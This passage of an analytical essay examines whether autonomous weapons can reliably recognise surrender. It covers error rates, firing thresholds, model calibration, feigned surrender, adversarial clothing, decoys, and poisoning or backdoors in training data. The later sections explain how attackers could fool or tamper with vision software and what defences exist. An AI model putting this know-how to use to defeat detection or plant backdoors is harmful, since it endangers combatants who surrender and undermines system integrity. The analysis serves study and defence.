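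A developer who tests the detector on equal numbers of surrendering and fighting people will find that 95% of its alerts are genuine, but in the field most of its alerts may be false. The last column matters more for safety. When a surrounded unit starts to give up and the base rate rises from 2% to 20%, a "no surrender" reading becomes 12 times as likely to be wrong, even though the detector works as well as before. Commanders will rarely know the base rate, and it can change within minutes if one soldier's surrender encourages others.

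### Operators who stop believing the alerts

Suppose the detector sends each alert to an operator, who decides whether the weapon should hold its fire. Seven in ten of these alerts will be false. People who receive that many false alarms tend to respond more slowly or stop responding, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect and hospital staff call alarm fatigue. Nurses have turned down or switched off monitor alarms that kept sounding for harmless reasons.

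In laboratory experiments, many people respond to an alarm about as often as it has been right in the past. An operator who did this without looking at the video would accept 28% of the alerts. He would dismiss about 14 of the 19 genuine ones, so the weapon would attack about 15 of the 20 surrendering people instead of one. A real operator should do better because he can check the video, but he may not have time.

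Engineers could make the alerts more believable by making the detector stricter. Suppose a stricter setting cuts the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% but raises the miss rate from 5% to 20%. The detector then gives about 26 alerts, of which 62% are genuine. If the weapon automatically holds its fire at every alert, the stricter setting is worse, because the weapon attacks four surrendering people instead of one. But if an operator makes the decision, and accepts alerts only as often as they have proved genuine, the number attacked falls from 15 to 10. The best setting therefore depends on whether a person or the weapon acts on the alert.

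Readings that are nearly always right cause the opposite problem. An operator who checks the 932 "no surrender" readings will find only one error, so he may stop checking. Researchers who study automation call this complacency. If smoke later makes misses much more common, he is unlikely to notice.

### The firing threshold

A weapon that acts without an operator needs a rule for turning a probability into a decision. Let *p* be the probability that the person is surrendering, given everything the weapon has detected. Let *H* be the harm of attacking a surrendering person and *V* the cost of sparing a fighter, who may go on to kill someone. Firing has an expected cost of *pH*, and holding fire has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*V*. Firing therefore has the lower expected cost only when

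$$pH < (1-p)V, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p < \frac{V}{V+H}$$

If *H* is 99 times *V*, the threshold is 1%. After a "no surrender" reading from the 95% detector, the probability of surrender is 1 in 932, or about 0.1%, so the rule permits firing. An alert raises the probability to 28%, so the weapon should hold its fire even though the alert is probably false. Frequent false alerts damage an operator's trust, but they don't justify an automatic weapon ignoring an alert.

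Adding up the harm across all 1,000 encounters, in units of *V*, confirms this. The total would be 20 × 99 = 1,980 for a weapon that fired at everybody, 980 for one that never fired, and 148 for one that followed the detector (99 for the single miss and 49 for the spared fighters).

If smoke raises the miss rate to 60% and leaves the false-alarm rate unchanged, the detector misses 12 surrendering people, who are now among 943 "no surrender" readings. The probability that a person with this reading is surrendering is then about 1.3%, which is above the threshold. If the weapon still fires on this reading, the weighted total of its errors is 1,237, which is worse than if it never fired.

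The weapon can act correctly only if it can detect that its miss rate has risen. If one encounter in ten took place in such smoke, the average miss rate would be 10.5% and the average probability of surrender after a "no surrender" reading would be about 0.2%, so a weapon that relied on these averages would keep firing in the smoke.

It does not need to know its miss rate exactly. A "no surrender" reading permits firing as long as

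$$m < \frac{(1-b)(1-f)}{b}\cdot\frac{V}{H}$$

The table shows the limit when 2% of people are surrendering and the false-alarm rate is 5%.

| *H* as a multiple of *V* | Firing threshold | Miss rate must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | No limit |
| 99 | 1% | 47% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 4.7% |
| 9,999 | 0.01% | 0.5% |

In the first row, the base rate is already below the threshold, so the weapon could fire without any detector. In the third, the weapon could not fire even in clear air with the 95% detector. The answer depends heavily on a ratio that nobody can measure. *V* also varies from case to case. It is large for a fighter about to shoot at someone and small for one asleep in a dugout far behind the front.

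### Confidence scores that stay high

Most classifiers attach a confidence score to each answer, and engineers might use it to calculate *p*. This works only if the scores are well calibrated, so that, for example, about 80% of the predictions made with 80% confidence are correct (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025, *Beyond Overconfidence*).

A calibrated score can still be useless. Software that gave every soldier in the example a 2% chance of surrendering would be perfectly calibrated, but it could not distinguish the soldiers who were surrendering from those who were not. Calibration is also hard to verify at very low probabilities. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of people with a "no surrender" reading are surrendering, testers would need about 3,000 such readings without a miss. They would also have to reproduce the conditions and the base rate of the battle.

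Scores that are calibrated in tests may not stay calibrated under distribution shift, when the images differ from those used in training and testing. Hekler and colleagues compared three older image classifiers with three newer ones on 97 altered versions of a standard photograph collection. The older networks tended to be overconfident, and became more so as the damage to the images increased. The newer ones were underconfident on ordinary images, meaning they were right more often than their scores implied. Damage also raised their confidence relative to their accuracy, but this mostly offset their underconfidence, so their scores became better calibrated.

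This is encouraging for newer networks, but engineers could easily undo the benefit. Underconfidence is a calibration error, and engineers usually correct it by rescaling the scores after training until they match the network's accuracy on familiar pictures. In Hekler and colleagues' tests, rescaling worked well on those pictures. But at the two highest levels of damage, every rescaling method they tried left one of the newer networks worse calibrated than before. An army that tuned its detector on clear-day video might likewise remove the underconfidence that would have protected people in smoke.

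Other measures work better. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models for eight tasks, then tested them on real changes such as a new hospital scanner or a different location. Starting from a large network trained on other images improved calibration under these changes, as did combining the answers of several models. Better calibration on unfamiliar images often came with worse calibration on familiar ones. A weapon designer could probably accept that, because in the example the probability in clear air is a tenth of the threshold. A moderate error there would not change the decision, but in smoke it might.

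Vision-language models can fail more completely. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) gave two small models 100 photographs of food, with four possible answers for each, and damaged the photographs in six ways. The models stayed fairly accurate under most of the damage. But when Ferdous cut the brightness to 15% and added noise, one model's accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, slightly worse than guessing. Its stated confidence fell by only three percentage points, to 87%.

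Ferdous also measured confidence without asking the model for it, by averaging the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answers. In strong glare, this average separated right answers from wrong ones well. In the darkest pictures, it fell by only six points and no longer separated them reliably. Rescaling the scores to fit undamaged photographs increased the calibration error in the dark.

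The study was small, and both models had only about two billion parameters, so larger ones may do better. Ferdous recommends checking the quality of the image before it reaches the model instead of relying on a confidence threshold. Engineers could measure a surrender detector's miss rate at many levels of light, contrast and distance. The weapon could then measure the current conditions and look up the worst miss rate recorded in similar ones. In untested conditions, it should assume that the detector cannot recognise surrender.

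### Declining to answer

So far, the weapon has had to choose between firing and holding its fire for good. It could also abstain, which means declining to classify the person for now and looking again. Let *c* be the cost of another look, including the delay, and suppose that the second look settles the question. Looking again is then the cheapest choice when *c* is less than both *pH* and (1 − *p*)*V*, or

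$$\frac{c}{H} < p < 1 - \frac{c}{V}$$

If *H* is 99 times *V* and taking another look gives up a fifth of *V*, the weapon should look again whenever the probability is between about 0.2% and 80%. It could still fire at 0.1% in clear air, but it should hold its fire and look again at 1.3% in smoke or 28% after an alert. Like extra video frames, a second look helps only if something has changed in the meantime.

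The formula is easy to program, but the weapon must also abstain in the right cases. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) tested abstention with 300 questions about short videos. The model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, saw up to 18 frames from each video and gave each answer a confidence score. When Ortiz accepted nearly all the answers, 23.6% of them were wrong. Accepting only the more confident answers cut the error rate to 9.4% but left 36.3% of the questions unanswered.

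Ortiz then showed the model only six frames from each video. Its median confidence stayed at 0.9, and Ortiz concludes that the model cannot detect when it lacks evidence. But Ortiz also reports that the same threshold now accepted answers to only 53.7% of the questions, and that about 9% of those answers were still wrong. The model's confidence had therefore fallen in enough cases to keep the error rate steady. Removing frames also leaves the remaining ones sharp, whereas smoke or darkness would obscure them.

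Abstention seems to work less well on damaged images. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) tested it on artificially damaged photographs and on medical images from an unfamiliar hospital system. The more the images differed from the training data, the less well abstention separated easy cases from hard ones. In *Know What You do not Know* (2025), three vision-language models were more likely to refuse to answer when a picture was heavily blurred than when it was full of random noise, which they sometimes mistook for the dots of a pointillist painting. Such noise is common in video shot in poor light.

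Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, put together 2,079 questions about pictures and documents and made about half of them unanswerable, for example by covering or darkening the part that contained the answer. With ordinary instructions, GPT-5 declined to answer only 4.9% of the unanswerable science questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 1.2%. When the instructions stressed the consequences of a wrong answer, the figures rose to 37.2% and 41.7%.

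Adding a second copy of the model to check the first one's answers raised Claude's figure to 82.9%, even with the ordinary instructions. But its score on answerable questions fell from 60.7% to 38.2%, partly because it declined many of those too. A weapon with this fault would be safe but would seldom fire. Newer models have since replaced both of these and may abstain more sensibly, but they are worth testing on damaged or contradictory evidence, such as an image of a man half hidden by smoke. The older models abstained when evidence was missing altogether, but they tried to interpret evidence of this kind and answered anyway.

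### "No surrender seen" and "seen not to be surrendering"

The results change a lot if the detector separates people whose hands are plainly down from people whose hands it can't find. Suppose smoke hides the arms of 58% of people, whether or not they are surrendering, and the detector is still right about 95% of the rest. A detector with only two outputs would again miss about 60% of the surrendering people. The table shows the average results with three outputs.

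| Output | Surrendering | Fighting | Chance that the person is surrendering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrender seen | 8.0 | 20.6 | 28% |
| Seen not to be surrendering | 0.4 | 391.0 | 0.1% |
| Cannot tell | 11.6 | 568.4 | 2% |

A reading of "seen not to be surrendering" is as trustworthy as "no surrender" was in clear air, so the weapon could still fire at 391 fighters. "Cannot tell" adds no information, so the probability of surrender stays at the base rate of 2%, which is above the threshold for holding fire. The total cost is about 631 if the weapon fires only at people it has seen not to be surrendering, and about 1,211 if it treats "cannot tell" as "no surrender".

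The calculation assumes that smoke hides surrendering people and others equally. If surrendering people are harder to see because they lie flat, more than 2% of the people in the "cannot tell" group will be surrendering.

The second output needs positive evidence of something incompatible with surrender. Sparrow observes that units firing their weapons have clearly not surrendered, and clear video of a man firing is about the best evidence a camera can provide. A rifle in his hands is weaker evidence. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) warns that a soldier laying down his weapon and raising his hands could look, to a machine's sensors, much like one preparing to shoulder a weapon and attack. Lowered hands are weaker evidence still, since he may be wounded. All of this evidence must be recent, because the man may have surrendered since then.

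### What to do when the weapon cannot tell

On these figures, a weapon that cannot detect whether a soldier is surrendering should not fire, but the law does not clearly require this. Additional Protocol I requires an attacker who is in doubt whether someone is a civilian to presume that he is, but it contains no similar presumption that an enemy soldier is surrendering. A gunner may therefore fire into smoke at enemy soldiers who have given no sign of surrender that he could reasonably have noticed.

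There are reasons to hold a weapon to a stricter rule than a gunner. The gunner can see roughly as much as any other soldier in his place. A weapon with a narrow camera, or with software that fails at dusk, may miss a gesture that would be obvious to a person and may therefore count as surrender under Article 41. A drone also has no crew to protect, so it can often wait.

The ICRC adds that using an autonomous weapon does not excuse an army from taking precautions that would have been feasible with another weapon. Its point concerns harm to civilians, but the same reasoning could apply to surrender. An army that has a drone able to circle and look again would struggle to justify sending one that cannot.

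Holding fire also has to be physically possible. A hovering drone can stay where it is, but a diving one must turn away while it can still miss. If its software has not determined by then whether the person is surrendering, it has to abort the attack and steer the drone somewhere harmless. Where an operator cannot supervise and deactivate a weapon, the ICRC wants it to have a mechanism that destroys or disables it. But a drone that destroyed itself beside the person it was supposed to spare would not protect him.

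Holding fire is sometimes the worse error. Suppose an unidentified figure is running at a trench full of soldiers and, if he is an attacker, the harm from sparing him is ten times the usual *V*. The threshold rises to about 9%, and a 2% chance that he is surrendering no longer stops the weapon. A commander might reasonably set *V* that high for a particular trench during an assault. If he did so everywhere, the weapon would fire by default whenever it could not see. However, enemies could exploit a weapon that holds fire when it cannot see, for instance by making smoke.

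### Whether a prohibition can have a price

Many lawyers would reject the threshold because an army may not weigh the ban on attacking people who have surrendered against other considerations. Article 41 has no exception for cases in which sparing someone would put the army at a great disadvantage. The formula, however, permits an attack on a man who is almost certainly surrendering if *V* is large enough. The ICRC holds that deciding who is protected calls for judgements about context, and that nobody can reduce these judgements to formulae or numerical values in a weapon's targeting software.

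The formula also protects each surrendering person less when fewer people surrender, which should worry even people who are comfortable with such trade-offs. When 20 people in 1,000 are surrendering, it allows a miss rate of up to 47%. When only 2 are, it allows any miss rate, so the weapon would not need a detector at all. Yet a man's right not to be attacked does not depend on how many of his comrades have given up. The miss rate matters to him, and in the smoke example the detector has a 60% chance of missing him, however unlikely it was that the weapon's target was surrendering when it fired.

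Sparrow considers the argument that an autonomous weapon is acceptable as long as its chance of striking someone who has surrendered stays below some reasonable threshold. He notes that this chance would depend on how often the weapon fails to recognise surrender and how likely its targets are to surrender after launch. He objects that the duty to take precautions may be owed to the particular person whose life is at stake. If so, a pre-launch calculation about targets in general may not fulfil that duty, because nobody has assessed whether that person has surrendered.

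A defender of the calculation can reply that every attack carries some chance of hitting a person who is surrendering. If *H* were infinite, the threshold would be zero, and no soldier could ever fire either. The legal test avoids this result because it depends on what the attacker could reasonably have discerned. Suppose two drones each attack a man when there is a 0.5% chance that he is surrendering. The first could have circled for five more seconds and seen his hands, but the second had no time. The simple threshold treats the two attacks alike, though a court might distinguish them. The version with a second look is closer to the legal test, because under it the first drone would look again.

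Anyone who rejects *H* and *V* still has to deal with the probabilities, which do not depend on them. With a 60% miss rate, 12 of the 943 people whom the detector reports as not surrendering are surrendering. An attack that fails the threshold test even with a modest value of *H* is hard to call reasonable, but passing the test does not make an attack lawful.

Error rates also matter for the separate rule against denying quarter, which forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC argues that anti-personnel autonomous weapons that cannot recognise surrender may break this rule, particularly if an army uses them in swarms or otherwise on a large scale. If a commander sends such weapons into smoke, knowing that they miss 60% of surrenders in those conditions, the commander can estimate beforehand how many of the people who surrender will be attacked.

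## Feigned surrender and attacks on the vision system

The error rates so far assumed that nobody was trying to fool the weapon. An enemy who learns that it spares people with raised hands has a reason to raise his own, even if he does not intend to surrender. More accurate posture detection does not prevent this deception, because his hands really are raised. Human soldiers can be fooled in the same way. An enemy can also manipulate what the camera sees, so that the software misreads a posture that a person would easily recognise.

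### Three cases and the evidence for them

On 23 March 2003, a few days into the invasion of Iraq, US Marines fought their way into Nasiriyah. In CBS News' *Tale Of Two Battlefronts*, a US general said that Iraqis outside the city had faked a surrender and killed about ten Marines who were preparing to accept it. BreakingNews.ie, also relying on US officials, reports nine dead and about 40 wounded. According to DVIDS, the US military's media service, Iraqi soldiers also showed a white flag that day and artillery fire followed. A Pentagon lawyer quoted in DVIDS's *Iraqi Regime* said Iraq had misused white flags in the same way in the 1991 Gulf War.

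All of this comes from one side, mostly within days of the event. Crimes of War's *Guerrilla War, “Deadly Deception,” and Urban Combat* (2003) treats the incidents as allegations. According to a later official history, Marine Corps University's *An-Nasiriyah*, one company lost men on 23 March to Iraqi mortars and rockets, and then to American A-10 aircraft whose controller believed no Marines were that far north. The same history says the task force had no Marines killed in the city after that day. Some deaths first blamed on a ruse may therefore have had other causes, though Iraqis could also have faked a surrender elsewhere in the battle.

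Human Rights Watch's *Conduct of the Ground War* begins its account of Iraqi violations with a list that includes human shields and misuse of the red crescent but not feigned surrender. The list concerns harm to civilians, so the omission is only weak evidence that Iraqi forces did not feign surrender.

There is better evidence that the reports made American troops more suspicious. Lieutenant General John Abizaid said US forces would be "much more cautious", while another general said they would go on accepting surrenders. In *Perfidy in Iraq* (2003), a Heritage Foundation opinion column written three days after the reported ruse, retired army major Dana Dillon said soldiers had become far more likely to shoot Iraqis who behaved incorrectly while surrendering. He gave no figures. Jasutis and colleagues repeat his account but cite only him, so they don't confirm it independently. If he was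 right, the extra suspicion would have been most dangerous for people who were frightened, deafened or wounded, because they are the most likely to get the procedure wrong.

The Sri Lankan case also comes from Dillon's column. In February 2001, he asked the head of the Sri Lankan army why it reported killing many of the separatist Tamil Tigers but capturing very few. A subordinate began to talk about training problems and the rebels' "suicidal" nature, but the general stopped him and said that the Tigers often hid armed fighters and suicide bombers among people who were surrendering. Few soldiers would risk taking a prisoner, so they shot Tigers on sight.

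If this is true, it is the clearest of the three cases in which false surrenders led soldiers to stop accepting real ones. But the general was trying to explain a suspicious shortage of prisoners, his subordinate had started to give other reasons, and Dillon describes no particular incident. An army that kills people who surrender has a strong motive to claim that they were faking. Even if many of them were, shooting everyone on sight would be unlawful, because rebels who genuinely surrender are still protected when others fake it.

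The third case is from Mosul in July 2017, when Iraqi forces were clearing the last Islamic State (ISIS) fighters from the city. *Mosul ISIS fighters feigning surrender in order to attempt suicide attacks* (Kolinovsky, 2017) reports the account of Stephen Townsend, the American general in charge of the coalition. An ISIS commander had sent word that he wanted to surrender a large group. The Iraqi commander sensed something was wrong and told them to come out a few at a time, unarmed and with their hands up. They refused, and a wave of suicide attacks followed that afternoon. Townsend concluded that ISIS had wanted to get a crowd of attackers close to Iraqi lines.

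That is his inference, since the fighters never came out, but Jasutis and colleagues report the feigned surrender as a fact. The Iraqis received the offer as a message, so a camera would have had nothing to classify.

Officially, the Iraqis continued to accept surrenders afterwards. Townsend said the next day that other fighters seemed seriously interested in giving up, and that the Iraqis would accept only unconditional surrender. Footage catalogued in WITNESS's *Iraqi Forces Said to Throw IS Fighters Off Cliff, Shoot Them Dead* appears to show men in uniform killing captives in Mosul that week, but nothing connects those killings to the suspected ruse.

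The three cases show how quickly an army can come to believe that the enemy is faking surrender, sometimes on poor evidence, but they do not show how often soldiers fake it. *Iraq Flouting Laws of War, Geneva Conventions* (Garamone, 2003), from the US military's press service, explained the ban on feigned surrender by saying that troops who have met such tricks would be reluctant to accept later surrenders.

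### How raised hands could switch a weapon off

Sparrow accepts that soldiers may attack people who seem to be surrendering if they can reasonably conclude that the surrender is a trick. A machine would therefore have to tell real intentions from feigned ones, which he considers much harder than recognising the signal. If it can't, enemy soldiers could put their hands up whenever the machine came within range and start fighting again when it left.

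Engineers could program the weapon to discount raised hands, but it would then kill people who were really surrendering. No setting can protect them without also protecting people who feign surrender, as long as the two look the same.

Feigned surrender quickly makes alerts less useful, as the example of 1,000 encounters shows. As before, 20 people are surrendering, 980 are fighting, and the detector correctly classifies about 95% of each group. Suppose 10% of the fighters raise their hands without meaning it, and the detector detects their posture as well as anyone else's.

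| | People | Reported as surrendering |
|---|---|---|
| Surrendering | 20 | 19 |
| Feigning surrender | 98 | 93 |
| Fighting openly | 882 | 44 |
| Total | 1,000 | 156 |

Without feigning, 28% of the alerts were genuine. With it, only about 12% are, although the detector reads postures just as accurately. An operator who believed alerts only as often as they had proved genuine would now let the weapon attack about 18 of the 20 surrendering people, compared with 15 before. If the general's account is right, the Sri Lankan soldiers had stopped believing surrenders altogether.

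By contrast, an automatic weapon that follows the threshold rule should hold fire whenever the chance of surrender is above 1%, if wrongly attacking a surrendering person is 99 times as bad as sparing a fighter. It would therefore spare everyone who triggers an alert, even though each has only a 12% chance of surrendering sincerely. The enemy can exploit this by feigning surrender. If all 980 fighters raised their hands, the detector's output would carry no information and everyone would have the same 2% chance of being sincere. Because 2% is still above the threshold, the weapon should never fire.

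Suppose instead that the harm is only nine times as great, so that the threshold is 10%. The weapon holds its fire until about 14% of the fighters are feigning. Beyond that point, the probability that an alert is a genuine surrender falls below the threshold, and the weapon may fire at everyone with raised hands, including the 19 people whose surrender it correctly detected. A small increase in feigning could therefore remove the protection of everyone who is genuinely surrendering.

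The share who feign will not stay at 10% either, because it depends on how the weapon responds. If the weapon fires at everyone whose hands are down, a soldier caught in the open improves his chances by raising his, unless it fires at people with raised hands just as often. Firing at half of those who raise their hands would kill half of the sincere people and still leave other soldiers a good reason to feign. To deter feigning by force alone, the weapon would have to ignore raised hands when deciding whether to fire.

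There is less reason for a drone to go that far than for a soldier. In the ambush that US officials described at Nasiriyah, the Marines were vulnerable because they had gone forward to accept the surrender, but a drone can hold fire without anyone going forward. If it wrongly spares a man who is faking, the immediate result is that he survives to fight later, which may be serious but does not expose troops to an ambush. The danger is much greater if troops rely on the drone's reading and walk out to collect him. The same alert could therefore be reliable enough for holding fire but not nearly reliable enough for telling soldiers that it is safe to approach.

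### Surrendering to a machine that takes no prisoners

Even a genuine surrender to a drone can cause problems. Soldiers who surrender to troops normally spend the rest of the war as prisoners, but those who surrender to a drone far from any troops may not be taken prisoner at all. Sparrow argues that if no manned unit is near enough to capture them, they would be within their rights to take up arms again after a reasonable time.

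Soldiers would then lose very little by surrendering. They would escape the attack but remain in the war, and they would know this when they raised their hands. Sparrow fears that armies would come to suspect every surrender to an autonomous weapon of being perfidious, a result he calls disastrous.

Two soldiers might put their hands up under the same drone, wait three hours and then go back to their unit. The first meant to surrender but left when he saw that nobody was coming. The second planned from the start to go back as soon as the drone left. On Sparrow's view, the first has done nothing wrong and the second has faked a surrender, even though their videos could be identical.

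The weapon does not have to tell the two men apart before its next attack, because either one becomes a target again once he is carrying a rifle and fighting, whatever he meant three hours earlier. But if he raises his hands a second time, Sparrow points out, one would have to be extremely confident that he was faking both times to attack him. The first attempt might have been sincere, and a man who lied once may mean it now that he is hurt or out of ammunition. The software would also have to identify him as the same man, which is difficult because trackers lose people who walk behind obstacles such as trucks.

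Ten soldiers could surrender every time a drone appeared, forcing the other side to keep sending more, without anybody breaking the law in a way that a court could prove. An army facing this would be tempted to say that nobody can surrender to a machine that can't take custody. That would remove the need to recognise surrender, but Sparrow thinks it would arguably make such weapons unethical in a wide range of roles. A better answer is to have troops close enough to capture people who surrender, because the prospect of capture gives anyone who plans to go on fighting a reason not to surrender.

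### Stopping fire to avoid attention

A soldier who goes quiet when a drone is overhead is not necessarily feigning surrender. Sparrow notes that it isn't perfidious to stop firing when a stronger enemy appears, in the hope of escaping notice or seeming not worth attacking. A soldier who crouches still in a ditch claims no legal protection and has none, so the enemy may attack him.

Software could misclassify a pause in shooting as a feigned surrender. Suppose a system spares a soldier because he has stopped shooting, records him as surrendering, and then detects him firing again an hour later. If it now marks him as someone who fakes surrender, it may discount his raised hands when he really does give up, even though he never signalled surrender the first time. A system should therefore record a feigned surrender only when a soldier gives a clear signal, such as raised hands, and then commits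 a hostile act.

Even then, the link between the surrender and the attack may be wrong. When artillery fires after someone shows a white flag, the people with the flag may not know about the guns or control them. The men surrendering and the men shooting may be different people, as at Goose Green.

### Watching for longer, and keeping the recording

Watching a soldier for longer helps rule out some false alarms, since one who raises his arms while climbing out of a trench soon lowers them. It helps less with deliberate deception, because a soldier feigning surrender can keep his hands up until he thinks the drone has gone.

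A drone that keeps a surrendering soldier standing in the open for an hour takes him out of the battle for that hour, whether or not he is sincere. But the drone can't do anything else while it guards him. If each drone can watch for 30 minutes and needs another 30 to change its battery and return, guarding one man without a gap takes two drones, and guarding men who have scattered may take two for each of them.

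Watching a person for longer is more useful when they have somewhere to go to surrender. Kyiv Post describes a video, which it could not verify, of a Russian soldier throwing pieces of metal at a Ukrainian drone. The drone stayed with him, and he eventually raised his hands and walked towards the Ukrainian positions. Walking was better evidence of his intentions than raising his hands, because each step made it harder for him to go back to fighting. A system that treated his earlier throwing as proof of hostile intent might have killed him after he changed his mind.

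The Iraqi commander in Mosul used a similar test. People who really want to surrender can easily leave their weapons behind and come out in small groups, but meeting those conditions would ruin a plan for a mass suicide attack. A drone with a loudspeaker could in principle set similar conditions, though they would expose only some deceptions. A man who just wants the drone to leave can comply with every condition short of capture. Failure to comply would not prove bad faith either, since he may not have heard or understood the instructions.

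Sparrow also writes that a soldier who fakes surrender to an autonomous weapon may escape punishment unless the weapon records the incident and people later see the footage and prosecute him. If the weapon can't transmit the footage at the time, the enemy may destroy the evidence by destroying the weapon.

Investigators could also have used a recording from Nasiriyah to check whether anyone faked a surrender there at all. The footage might equally show that the weapon's own side had fired on people who were surrendering, which is a good reason to store it where the unit concerned cannot delete it.

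Recording is a weak deterrent, though. A soldier who expects a drone to kill him within seconds will not worry much about a trial that may never happen. Convicting him would require identifying a muddy figure a few dozen pixels tall, capturing him, and showing that he intended to betray the enemy's trust when he raised his hands. Video of him raising his hands and later shooting would not be enough to show this, because he might have changed his mind or panicked when somebody else opened fire. Prosecution is more likely to deter the commanders who order such tricks, because they have time to think about the consequences and may leave other evidence behind.

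Armies have their own reasons to forbid feigned surrender. Jasutis and colleagues write that the enemy distrusts units known for perfidy, which makes it harder for those units to surrender later, and that soldiers who learn of perfidy on their own side can lose faith in their leaders. These harms arise when human enemies remember the trick. If soldiers thought that a machine kept no memory between flights, fooling it might seem harmless, at least until the other side changed the machine's settings.

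### Patterns that the software misreads

The other kind of deception attacks the software. A neural network turns an image's pixels into scores, such as how likely a region is to contain a person. Some changes that mean nothing to a human observer can change those scores greatly, and an adversarial pattern is a design made to do this. Printed on clothing, it might make the person detector miss the wearer or the pose estimator misplace the wearer's wrists.

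In experiments since 2019, researchers have used printed clothing to hide people from widely used person detectors. The clothing usually works less well on real video than in digitally edited pictures, because cloth folds, light changes and the wearer turns round. Most of the filming has also been at close range. Published trials against military drones in the field are hard to find, and there appear to be none against surrender-recognition software, since no such software is public. The clothing's success rate in combat is therefore unknown.

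The pattern would often fail because of distance. With the better of the two cameras described earlier, a design 40 centimetres wide on a man's chest is only about seven pixels wide at 100 metres, so most of its detail is lost. At 20 metres it is about 33 pixels wide, but a drone diving at 100 kilometres an hour is 0.7 seconds from impact, and the decision whether to strike has probably already been made. A camera pointing steeply down captures mostly helmet and shoulders. Body armour and mud cover the chest, and a thermal camera may not register printed colours at all.

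A hovering drone is easier to fool. Through a 10-degree zoom lens at 100 metres, the same design is about 44 pixels wide, and it may stay in view for minutes.

The enemy also has to know something about the network. A design made against one network often works less well against another, so armies have a reason to keep their software secret and change it often. But the enemy can recover crashed drones, and may eventually have a copy of the software to experiment with. Engineers can train the network on known patterns, much as training on damaged pictures helped the small camouflage program described earlier. This protects against those patterns, but the enemy can make new ones.

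Vision-language models may be open to cruder tricks that don't require an attacker to calculate anything. In Cho and colleagues' test of mimed actions, a background that didn't fit the action was enough on its own to make Gemini 1.5 Flash much less accurate, even though nobody had designed the backgrounds to attack that model in particular. These models also read text in images, so words on a wall or a placard might influence their answers.

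Using decoys requires even less knowledge of the software. A shop dummy with its arms up has the posture of a surrendering man, and a heat source inside might make it look human on a thermal camera. Suppose an army set up 50 of them among the 1,000 people in the original example, where nobody feigned. If the detector flagged 95% of the dummies, the share of alerts that were genuine would fall from 28% to about 16%. After checking many dummies, an operator might ignore a man who was surrendering and standing very still.

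Clothing that merely hides its wearer from software is probably a lawful ruse, like camouflage. It is closer to perfidy if soldiers kill or capture someone by wearing clothing that makes software detect a surrender. But the treaty definition, which Crimes of War quotes, refers to leading an adversary "to believe" that he must grant protection. If no human saw the image, a court would have to decide whether deceiving the weapon counted as deceiving the army that sent it.

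### When the trick hides a real surrender

Clothing that protects a fighter by stopping camera software from detecting him as a person may endanger him once he surrenders. If the software misses him, a weapon that finds its targets by heat and radar could still aim at him without checking whether his hands are raised. He may not know the clothing has this effect if his army issued it.

He could take the jacket off if he knew to and had time, but the enemy might shoot at any sudden movement.

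Some attackers might want the enemy's weapons to stop recognising surrender. The Marine Corps history describes Iraqi paramilitaries who threatened or shot soldiers unwilling to fight. A force like that would benefit from such a failure because its conscripts would gain nothing by raising their hands. It could also publish footage of the enemy killing conscripts who tried to surrender.

### Tampering with the training data

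An attacker who can reach the training data can attack the system without putting anything in front of the camera. They might relabel some pictures of surrendering people as pictures of fighters, or add examples that train the software to make a false association.

Changing a few labels can do a lot of damage. In the earlier example, 5% of the surrendering people in the training data hold their hands at shoulder height, and the rest raise them straight up. With 10,000 examples of surrender, that 5% is 500 examples. Someone who relabelled most of those 500 as fighters could teach the software that hands at shoulder height mean fighting, while leaving at least 95% of the surrender examples unchanged. The overall score would barely change. If the test pictures came from the same tampered collection, the software's mistakes on this pose would even be marked correct.

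A backdoor is harder to find. The attacker makes the software work normally unless a trigger appears, such as a particular mark on a sleeve, in which case it gives the answer the attacker chose. Ordinary tests will not reveal the backdoor because they don't include the trigger, which only the attacker knows. The mark could make the software classify armed fighters as surrendering, or surrendering people as fighters.

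Attackers could tamper with a surrender detector at several points in its development. An army would have hardly any real footage to train on, so it would probably start with a network that someone else had trained on public pictures and add acted or computer-generated scenes from contractors. Any of these suppliers could introduce errors, by accident or on purpose. No public evidence suggests that anyone has tampered with a military surrender detector, but successful tampering would be hard to notice from outside.

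Armies can reduce the risk by recording where each training example came from, having different people label the same material, and testing on footage that the suppliers never handled. They can also compare two networks trained on separate data, because a trigger planted in one is unlikely to affect the other. Adding a thermal camera makes a printed pattern less likely to work, and viewing the scene from several directions may expose a dummy.

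All these checks produce more disagreements, and so more cases in which the weapon can't determine whether someone is surrendering. As with smoke, an enemy could exploit a weapon that holds its fire in such cases, while one that fires would kill people who really are surrendering. A person looking at the picture would often quickly see that a man has his hands up, despite a strange pattern on his jacket, but the picture would not help them decide whether the surrender is genuine.

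## How reliable the system must be, and how humans compare

Soldiers also attack people who are trying to surrender, sometimes because they don't notice and sometimes because they don't care. A machine that did so less often would save lives, even if it still made many mistakes. Whether that would be good enough depends partly on what an army owes each person who surrenders to it.

### Three standards

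Sparrow describes three levels of reliability one could demand of a machine. The lowest, which he calls the empirical standard, is the actual record of soldiers in the field. It suits consequentialists, who judge an act by its results. Once a machine does as well as soldiers, using it in their place kills no more surrendering people, and any further improvement saves lives.

Sparrow points out that soldiers already fall short of what people expect of them, because some are negligent and some don't bother to check whether the enemy has surrendered. His reasonable expectation standard therefore requires a machine to do as well as a soldier who makes every reasonable effort to find out. The standard rests on the view, associated with Kant, that people have duties to one another even when breaking them would produce better results overall. On this view, an army has the same duties to a surrendering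 soldier whether it sends a robot or a person. Buchan's reasonable combatant test is similar to Sparrow's standard.

The highest standard is near perfection. A soldier who does his best and still shoots a surrendering man may deserve no blame, but the man had a right not to be attacked. Limited eyesight and attention excuse the soldier, but a machine's performance has no obvious upper limit. Sparrow asks for near perfection rather than perfection because nobody can prove that a system will never fail. He finds this standard harder to defend than the other two but thinks a case can be made for it, and he doesn't choose among the three.

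A hypothetical example shows where the standards differ. Suppose 1,000 people surrender, and 100 of them can raise only one hand because the other arm is wounded.

| | Missed by soldiers | Missed by software |
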